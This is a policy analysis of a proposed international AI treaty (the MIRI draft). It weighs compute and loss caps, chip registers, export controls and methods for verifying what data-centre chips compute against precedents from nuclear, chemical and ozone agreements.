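OpenAI's chief scientist published the figures because he wants developers to use loss as the unit instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that loss could inform shared safety standards. Each developer would commit not to train models below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Efficiency gains would not weaken this limit as they weaken a FLOP cap, because a developer that reached the same loss with fewer operations would still have reached the limit.

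But a limit on loss would miss other kinds of progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in reply that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving problems and writing code (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A developer that had reached a limit on loss would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

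The MIRI draft is stronger on this point because its definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning. Inspectors can also use FLOP to compare companies, whereas loss depends on the test text and on how each developer divides text into tokens. A treaty could use both measures, with a FLOP cap that applies before training and a loss limit that inspectors check during the run. Neither would detect improvements to an old model that come from better prompting.

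### How quickly the caps could change

Someone must be able to change a training cap, whatever unit it is measured in. The MIRI draft gives this power to the director-general of the technical body. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can lower the cap immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

The environmental precedent is slower but has a long record. The parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten its limits through a procedure called adjustment. It covers only chemicals already in the treaty, and governments don't have to ratify the changes. The text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, requires six months' notice of a proposal, and the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they can't agree, two-thirds of them can decide. The original rule also required that majority to account for at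 least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. An amendment, also published by UNEP, replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties.

An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, according to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* records that the parties adopted a set of changes on 7 December 1995 and that most took effect on 5 August 1996. Including the notice period before adoption, the process took at least 14 months from proposal to effect. Parties have nevertheless used the procedure at seven of their meetings, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*.

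The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for technical changes to its annexes, which include the lists of controlled chemicals. If its council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days later. If a member does object, the full conference decides. Members first changed the lists after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The new entries took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

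| Procedure | Time before a change takes effect | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | About a year or more | No |
| Technical change to the chemical weapons annexes | Several months to two years | It can only force a vote |
| Emergency change under the MIRI draft | None | Yes, if it is the United States or China |

At the threefold annual rate, a FLOP cap would lose almost three-quarters of its force in 14 months. The draft therefore needs a faster way to change the cap than either precedent offers, and the power it gives its director-general has no close equivalent in arms control. The head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency and issue temporary recommendations, but states are free to ignore them.

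An emergency cap may also last less than thirty days. The draft doesn't require council members to wait before using their vetoes, so the United States or China could cancel a cap on the day it is announced. The draft leaves open whether the director-general could reissue the order after thirty days.

### Two members, two vetoes

The Executive Council in the MIRI draft hardly resembles the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear inspections, though Scher and colleagues write that it emulates that board. The IAEA's board has 35 members and takes most decisions by majority, and no member has a veto. In June 2025, it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. Under the MIRI draft's rules, China alone could have blocked that finding.

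The joint US-Soviet commissions under the INF and START treaties are much closer precedents. Neither side could outvote the other, and they settled technical disputes by agreement. But those commissions dealt only with the two countries' own weapons, while the MIRI council could even amend the treaty without the consent of the other members, who could only suggest amendments. The Montreal Protocol can also bind a country against its will, but only after most of the world's countries have voted.

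In an emergency, the earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It site would instead have a 15-member council try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then decide by majority. If only the minimum of ten members attended, six states could keep an emergency cap in force over the objections of both the United States and China. That would protect the cap better, but neither government seems likely to agree to it.

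Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as a protection because it stops either power from loosening the caps alone under short-term pressure. But it also stops either from tightening them alone. Unlike a limit on warheads, a cap on FLOP weakens a little every month during a deadlock. The draft's first review conference would meet after three years, by which time the cap could have weakened by a factor of 27.

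It would help if the treaty lowered the cap threefold every year unless both members voted to hold it, because a veto would then favour caution. States have accepted automatic cuts before, in the original Montreal Protocol's timetable of reductions. But after four years of these cuts, the cap would be about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and a cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to stay off the treaty's register, could exceed it in less than two weeks.

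## Counting, locating and controlling the chips

Under the MIRI draft, governments would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and bring it into a monitored site within 120 days. They would then report every transfer of AI chips, let inspectors monitor chip factories, and refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty.

### What 16 chips can do

Scher and colleagues chose the number partly by working out how long 16 H100s would take to do something the treaty forbids. They assume that the owner trains with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but let an H100 work twice as fast, at about 1,980 trillion operations a second. They also assume 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips average half their top speed. Sixteen chips then perform:

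16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

At that speed, a developer with 16 undeclared chips could exceed the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days and the 10²³ limit on further training in 73 days. The outright ban on new models starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take two years to reach, and few people would wait that long.

The table extends the calculation to larger clusters. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' estimate of how easily states could find them.

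| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

Clusters of about 1,000 chips are the most worrying. At 2025 prices, the chips for one would cost about $30 million, which many companies could afford. Such a cluster could complete a banned training run in less than two weeks, and nobody knows whether inspectors would find it in time.

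An owner might also split a large cluster into small ones. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same job. Ten groups of 16 chips in ten towns would therefore break the rules if they trained one model together, but an inspector would first have to know that the groups existed.

The 16-chip limit also weakens as training methods improve. At the threefold annual rate, it would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after two years, and after three years even a single H100 would exceed it. Scher and colleagues concede that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they do not want governments to monitor them.

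### Declaring and moving them

The draft's register would also record each chip's serial number, where it has one, and how it connects to the others. START I is a close precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged updated data on their forces every six months and put unique identifiers on mobile missiles so that inspectors could tell them apart. But START I limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, whereas there are tens of millions of AI chips.

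The 120-day deadline has less support in the precedents. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states had 30 days to declare their weapons but ten years to destroy them. The United States finished in 2023, 26 years after the convention took effect. Chips are much safer to move than nerve gas, but the sites that receive them need enough space, power and cooling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some sites might have to expand first.

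Most of the computing power would remain where it is. A large data centre could stay privately owned as long as its owner admitted inspectors. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Scher and colleagues also consider a staged deadline, with ten days to declare and centralise sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another thirty for those above 10,000. This would give inspectors time to prepare for the difficult cases, but also let cheats use that time to hide chips. Governments made a similar compromise in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were harder to detect.

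Syria's case shows that a declaration can be incomplete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed or destroyed under international supervision. In 2017, Syrian forces used sarin in an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

A treaty covering privately owned chips would have some precedent. The United States amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, and in 1998, after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, it passed a law applying the convention's rules to American companies. Scher and colleagues suggest that if an American owner refused to give up its chips, the government could take them and pay compensation, as it does when it takes land for a road.

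### At the factory gate

Once the existing chips are on the register, inspectors have to keep it accurate. Under the draft, a government must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the technical body must approve the move. A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify its destruction, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and keep them.

The INF Treaty is the best precedent for monitoring new chips. Starting in 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Magna, Utah. They could watch the gates for up to thirteen years and weigh or X-ray vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no right to move freely inside the factories.

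This worked well at those two factories, but the monitoring ended in 2001. The treaty later collapsed over a cruise missile from a different Russian manufacturer.

Inspectors at the gate of a chip factory would have a harder job because an AI chip fits in a coat pocket and can look much like other chips from the outside. They would probably have to count the chips inside the factory. Under the draft, monitoring would start when factories make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly.

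The IAEA does something similar with nuclear material. Its inspectors check whether the material entering a plant matches what leaves and what remains. Chips should be easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly, whereas measurements of uranium powder always have some error. But chip factories discard many faulty chips, so inspectors would have to count those too.

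The semiconductor industry has counted and tracked chips on a small scale. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. According to the article, this is expensive, open to abuse and hard to do for millions of chips.

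Inspectors would have few factories to watch. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three of its plants support the process used for most AI chips. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit total production so that no country stockpiled enough chips to shorten its breakout time, the time it would need to build superintelligence after leaving the treaty.

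### The Taiwan problem

TSMC's main plants are in Taiwan, which could not easily sign an AI treaty because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

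The arrangement has lasted more than fifty years, although inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from trying to build a bomb. American pressure stopped its weapons work in the 1970s and again in 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist who worked for the CIA fled to the United States.

For chips, Taiwan would be the most important place to inspect, and China would have much more say over the inspections than it had in the nuclear case. China did not join the IAEA until 1984, well after the nuclear arrangement began. Under the MIRI draft, China would hold one of the two original council seats and a veto over the technical body. Taiwan would have to open its most valuable factories to an inspectorate half controlled by China, which claims the island as its own.

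An agreement would also need to control sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines. The draft presumes that parties will refuse to sell either to "entities outside a Party State". Read literally, that phrase includes TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the chips the treaty is meant to track. Without an exception for Taiwan, the treaty could cut off TSMC's supply of chipmaking machines.

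### Refusing sales to outsiders

Parties to the MIRI draft could normally buy AI chips from one another. Buying chipmaking machines would require the consent of every council member, because chips last only a few years but a factory can keep producing them. Without this rule, a country might join the treaty, build a chip industry and leave. Countries outside the treaty could normally buy neither chips nor machines, which would give them a reason to join.

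Several earlier arrangements have restricted trade in this way:

| Arrangement | Who agreed to it | Whose purchases it restricts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | The United States and its allies | The Soviet bloc and China | Limited sales of many technologies, including semiconductors; Japan's Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union tools for making quieter submarine propellers |
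| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | Supplier states, originally including the United States and the Soviet Union | States that do not put all their nuclear plants under safeguards | Set common rules for suppliers; exempted India in 2008, although India had never joined the NPT |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 states | The four states outside it | Stopped legal sales of many weapon ingredients to outsiders from 2000 |
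| Montreal Protocol | Every UN member | Countries outside it, of which none remain | Banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from outsiders from 1990 and exports to them from 1993 |

The Montreal Protocol has the best record of attracting members. Its trade limits were only part of the reason. Developing countries also received money to help them comply, and manufacturers found substitutes for the banned chemicals. AI chips have no good substitute, so losing access to them would hurt a country more. That strengthens the incentive to join but also makes smuggling more profitable.

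Smugglers also traded in ozone-destroying chemicals. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could detect and trace the emissions because the gas had spread through the atmosphere. A hidden data centre uses electricity and gives off heat, but it leaves no chemical trace that a laboratory on another continent can measure.

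The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest political match, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear exports to other countries while they were rivals during the Cold War. It is also a warning about exceptions, because India got an exemption from the group's rules largely through American lobbying.

### The chips already in use

All these precedents began with a smaller or slower-growing stock than the stock of chips an AI treaty would cover. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the total would have passed 35 million by December.

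The supply of new chips is growing just as quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

Much of the world's AI computing power would be easy to count. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of it in late 2025, and they could declare their holdings from their own records.

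AI computing power is more scattered by site. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites Epoch figures for more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction. Together they represent about 12 million H100s, equal to roughly 27% of the computing power in use worldwide. Most of the world's AI chips must therefore be elsewhere.

Even a very good count could miss too much. If it missed one-thousandth of 35 million H100-equivalents, 35,000 would go uncounted. On the draft's assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in about eight hours. In five and a half months, it could match the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

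Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty should monitor existing chips as well as new production, even if new chips soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. The calculation supports them, at least until the old chips wear out.

### Evidence from smuggling

Chip smuggling into China despite American export restrictions shows how badly governments can lose track of chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology stressed to Tavenner how uncertain such figures are. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows what fraction of all schemes that is.

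Feldgoise blames the way the industry sells chips. American companies design most of the chips sold abroad, but foreign factories make them, which limits what American police can see. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

Trade records may also reveal smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a case of smuggling to Russia, in which more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, passed through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

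This record is a partly unfair guide to how a treaty would perform, because smugglers have been evading rules that Beijing opposes and has no duty to enforce. If China were a party, its own customs officers would be responsible for finding the chips. But a government that wanted a secret stock could use the same resellers, and chips that have already been smuggled are the hardest to register. A treaty would probably have to promise their owners an amnesty to get them declared.

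### Checking where a chip is

American officials have hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments to follow the chips after export, according to a 2025 Reuters report recounted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such devices may catch a particular smuggler, but they would not work for millions of chips.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to use some method of detecting diverted chips. One option is a ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away.

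Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five kinds of location check and judged that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to use. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. They still want inspections as a supplement, because somebody has to follow up when a chip appears to be in the wrong place.

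In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately said the company could do the tracking. He made the claim to MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this account.

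In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in its annual defence act, and a final text was expected in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version approved by a House committee lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move chips away beforehand. The department would also have up to a year after the law passed to require the checks.

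A treaty could adopt location checks for new exports, but they would not find every existing chip. A chip that is offline does not respond to a ping, and an owner can refuse to install the software. On-chip mechanisms might eventually do more, but for now inspectors would have to find most existing chips by other means.

### Controls on a rival and controls with one

On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its AI chip export restrictions again. The new rule covers sales to data centres that rent out computing power (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that companies would also need licences to ship AI chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil (quoted in Political Wire, *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports*,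 2026). The aim is to stop Chinese customers from using American chips remotely. The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

The MIRI draft has looser rules on remote use. It would let outsiders rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would check what the chips were used for. The United States has no inspectors in Malaysian data centres, so it restricts chip sales instead.

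Scher and colleagues call the American chip controls "especially relevant" as a precedent for their transfer rules. The controls are good evidence that a state can restrict its own companies' sales. But the United States imposed them without China's consent, so they are weak evidence that two rivals could run a chip register together. China has every reason to evade such controls and make itself independent of them.

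China is already trying to build its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed the low orders to this effort, in which he thought China was many years behind. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had likewise found in February that permission to buy H200s did not appear to be changing China's plans. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

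If China succeeds, the offer of foreign chips will do little to draw it into a treaty, though it may still attract countries with no chip industry. Inspectors would also need the right to enter Chinese factories that do not depend on Nvidia or TSMC, which export controls cannot give them. The INF Treaty gave inspectors that right at missile factories, and the Soviet Union accepted them at Votkinsk only because the United States accepted them at Magna.

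## Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors with a complete register would know where the chips are, but not what they are computing. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, so a cluster can switch from one to the other without any change to the hardware.

Article VII of the MIRI draft requires continuous monitoring inside every declared facility. It lists possible methods and leaves the choice to the technical body. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

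Other proposals draw on much the same list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and is the source of the counts below. The eight are not independent, since Aaron Scher co-wrote three.

| Method | Proposals that include it | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 7 | Government inspectors at US nuclear plants |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 | IAEA cameras and seals |
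| Limits on the links between chips | 5 | Bombers altered under New START |
| Sensors and other devices outside the chip | 4 | IAEA radiation sensors |
| On-chip mechanisms | 4 | None close |
| Remote deactivation | 4 | Coded locks on US nuclear weapons in Europe |
| Re-running declared work | 3 | START I missile-test data |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks. Three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies) and could start with little preparation. The other three depend on technology that a determined state could probably get around until engineers make substantial progress on it.

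### Inspectors, cameras and seals

Physical inspections need no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that they could begin immediately if owners gave access to their data centres. An inspector who stays at a site can check that the racks and cables match the declared layout. Cameras can watch for changes around the clock, and a broken seal shows that someone has opened a cabinet, but none of these methods reveals what a chip is computing.

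The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. These tools work well because the inspectors are guarding objects. A camera can confirm that used fuel has not left its storage pond, and while it stays there, nobody is extracting plutonium from it. A camera can't confirm what chips are doing in the same way, because a data centre can change what it computes without moving anything.

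Cameras also depend on the host's consent. From February 2021, Iran withheld recordings from some of the IAEA's cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. The MIRI draft is stricter and would require an operator to shut down any chips that inspectors could no longer verify.

An AI inspectorate would have to put a rival government's officials inside a private company's building. The resident inspectors at American nuclear plants show that a private industry can operate for decades with officials on site, but those inspectors work for the US government and look for safety problems. The Soviet and American inspectors who lived beside each other's missile factories worked for a rival government, but they had to stay outside the factories.

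### Measuring power, heat and traffic

During training, chips repeatedly calculate, exchange results and update the model's parameters, so their electricity use rises and falls in a regular pattern. During inference, it follows user demand more closely. A sensor on a power cable can detect this difference without reading any data.

Measurements for a whole building are cruder. They show how much electricity a site uses and how much heat it gives off. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

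*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a November experiment on a single Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson clamped a probe around the chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, so that it would flag anything that looked different. The test included 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, hidden among ordinary inference. The model caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

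That result is impressive for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of sensors together. No one has yet shown that this works in a real data centre, where many customers' jobs start and stop at once.

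The monitor also depends on the recordings it starts from. If an operator includes forbidden work in them, the monitor may treat that work as normal and raise no alarm, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. Two other studies from 2026, both cited by Kimpson, instead used examples to teach software to recognise training. In ordinary conditions, the software was right 97% of the time in one study and 98% in the other. Detection fell as low as 43% against some disguises the software had not seen before, although a second test raised it to at least 98% in one of the studies.

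Identifying a chip's workload from its electrical signature is harder than detecting plutonium with the IAEA's radiation sensors. The signature can change whenever a developer rewrites the software, whereas plutonium gives off the same gamma rays whoever owns it.

### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Large-scale training uses many copies of a model at once, and the copies have to exchange corrections to their parameters after each step. During inference, when the copies only answer questions, they need to exchange little data. If the connections between groups of chips are slow enough, the chips can still do inference but cannot efficiently train a large model together.

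*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the gap using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It assumes two bytes for each correction and ten seconds for each training step. For inference, it assumes each of 72 chips produces 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes a token.

Training: 671 × 10⁹ × 2 ÷ 10 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹¹ bytes a second

Inference: 72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second

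Training therefore needs nearly 100,000 times as much communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin then built a prototype from two linked machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent two to three gigabytes a second between the machines, while a model answering questions sent about ten kilobytes a second. Image generation sent up to 700 kilobytes a second, below the proposed limit of one megabyte. They also tried a published training method that needs much less communication. It cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its bursts were still well over the limit.

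The prototype used only four chips, far fewer than a modern data centre has, and ran as software on the owner's machines, so the owner could have falsified the readings. A version for rival states would need hardware that the owner could not alter.

Slow links also don't prevent training inside a single group. Nvidia sells racks of 72 Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, one such rack could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in under three months. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, with a little conventional training in between, so a limit designed for pretraining may not stop it.

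States have agreed before to limit what dual-use equipment can do. Under New START, the United States altered 41 B-52 bombers and 56 submarine missile tubes so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible. A bandwidth limit would invite the same complaint, since replacing a network cable takes much less work than rebuilding a bomber.

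### Running the work again

Inspectors could also ask the operator what the chips did and repeat some of the work to check the answer. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, sets out a detailed design for this. MIRI also supervised the bandwidth experiment.

1. A device on the data centre's network copies the traffic going in and out. It turns each batch of data into a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data.
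2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and records what work produced it.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
4. Computers in a sealed room at the site repeat the work and compare the results.

The operator cannot later misrepresent what the chips did, because altered data would not match the hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a recording device of this kind in which several processors check one another, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

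Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya argues that operators can solve this by logging details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chips processed together.

Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. If a fraction p of it breaks the rules and they check n randomly chosen pieces, their chance of catching at least one violation is:

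1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 random checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching an operator who cheats on 1% of the work. To have the same chance of catching one who cheats on 0.1%, they need about 3,000 checks. These numbers don't depend on the size of the data centre.

The damage differs, though. At a site with a million H100s, 0.1% of the computing power equals 1,000 chips, enough to finish a banned training run in 12 days. Inspectors could make 3,000 new checks every day, which would leave a cheat almost no chance of going undetected for 12 days. This assumes that the operator's records cover everything the chips did and that each check detects any violation in the work it examines.

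START I's exchange of missile-test data is the closest precedent. During a test flight, instruments on a missile radio back data on its acceleration, engine performance and stage separation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave nearly all of these signals unencrypted and to hand over the recordings, along with the information needed to interpret them. This let each country estimate how much the other's missiles could carry.

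Both sides could also compare the recordings with signals picked up by their own antennas. Long-range missile launches are easy to detect, so they knew which recordings to expect. A data centre gives off no comparable signal when a computation begins, so the network device has to provide that evidence.

Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot combines network recording with repeated computation. The paper also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. The paper gives no detection rates.

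### Checking a secret without learning it

Repeating a company's work requires its data and usually its model, and an inspector who copied the model would have the whole product.

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem since the Cold War. A gamma-ray detector pointed at a warhead can confirm that it contains weapons-grade plutonium, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the design. To protect those details, scientists developed the information barrier, a sealed unit that analyses the measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

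An American system called CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could examine. Another, TRIS, used custom hardware to analyse a compressed radiation spectrum. In August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a system that measured a real plutonium weapon component in a closed container. The system tested six properties, including the mass and age of the plutonium, and showed the visitors the results only as coloured lights.

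A Princeton team kept the secret out of the electronics entirely. In an experiment published in 2016, it fired neutrons through arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes that stood in for warheads. The team had preloaded the detectors with the inverse of the expected pattern, so a matching object produced a blank result. Rearranging the cubes produced a detectable difference.

These experiments show that the idea can work for a fixed physical object, but no treaty has used an information barrier to confirm a warhead. The host fears that the barrier will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show a green light. Cankaya writes that after three decades, researchers have built mutually trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks.

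In Cankaya's design, the data centre's owner, the inspecting state and a third party would each bring their own computers to a sealed room. All three would repeat the work, and no result would leave unless they agreed. Instead of a shared chip, both sides would have to trust only simple parts, such as glass splitters that send the same light signal to several machines. Cankaya presents this as a working draft, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

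Cryptography might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. An article in Lawfare explains that a state could run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result was correct without revealing the data. One such method took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Without the proof, the same chip would need less than a second to process them. The method is far too slow to check everything, but it may be fast enough to check a small random sample.

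Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that describing verification as trustless is a category error. Governments would still have to trust the declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and trust their rival not to use inspections for spying. Nuclear inspections have never eliminated the need for trust, and he is right that engineering cannot do so for AI, but it can reduce how much each side has to take on faith.

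Concerns about secrecy helped defeat a proposed verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have required declarations from laboratories and drug plants and allowed visits to them. American officials argued that the visits would put confidential business information and biodefence secrets at risk. They also argued that the visits would not be intrusive enough to catch a determined cheat.

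The comparison with AI is uncomfortably close. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a biological weapon, and a company's most valuable secret may be a microbe that a visitor could take away on a swab.

Chemical companies were more willing to accept inspections and helped work out the rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention. During a challenge inspection, a plant may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. A data centre could not protect itself this way, because the inspectors would be there to examine the computers.

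The MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. IAEA safeguards make a larger concession by letting a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine. Governments might refuse to sign a treaty without some concession of this kind. But a government with a secret AI project would probably put it in a military data centre.

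### Chips that report on themselves

On-chip mechanisms could reveal more than outside sensors because they sit where the computation takes place. Current chips contain some of the necessary parts, and *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two. Attestation lets a chip prove that it is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Confidential computing creates a protected area inside the chip and lets an outsider verify what code is running there.

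The H100 also has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. A more secure design, which has been proposed, would add a separate guarantee processor that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how states might use such a processor in international agreements.

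Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and the ones a treaty would need most were generally the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records were ready to use, but secure FLOP counting on the chip still required research and had no working prototype.

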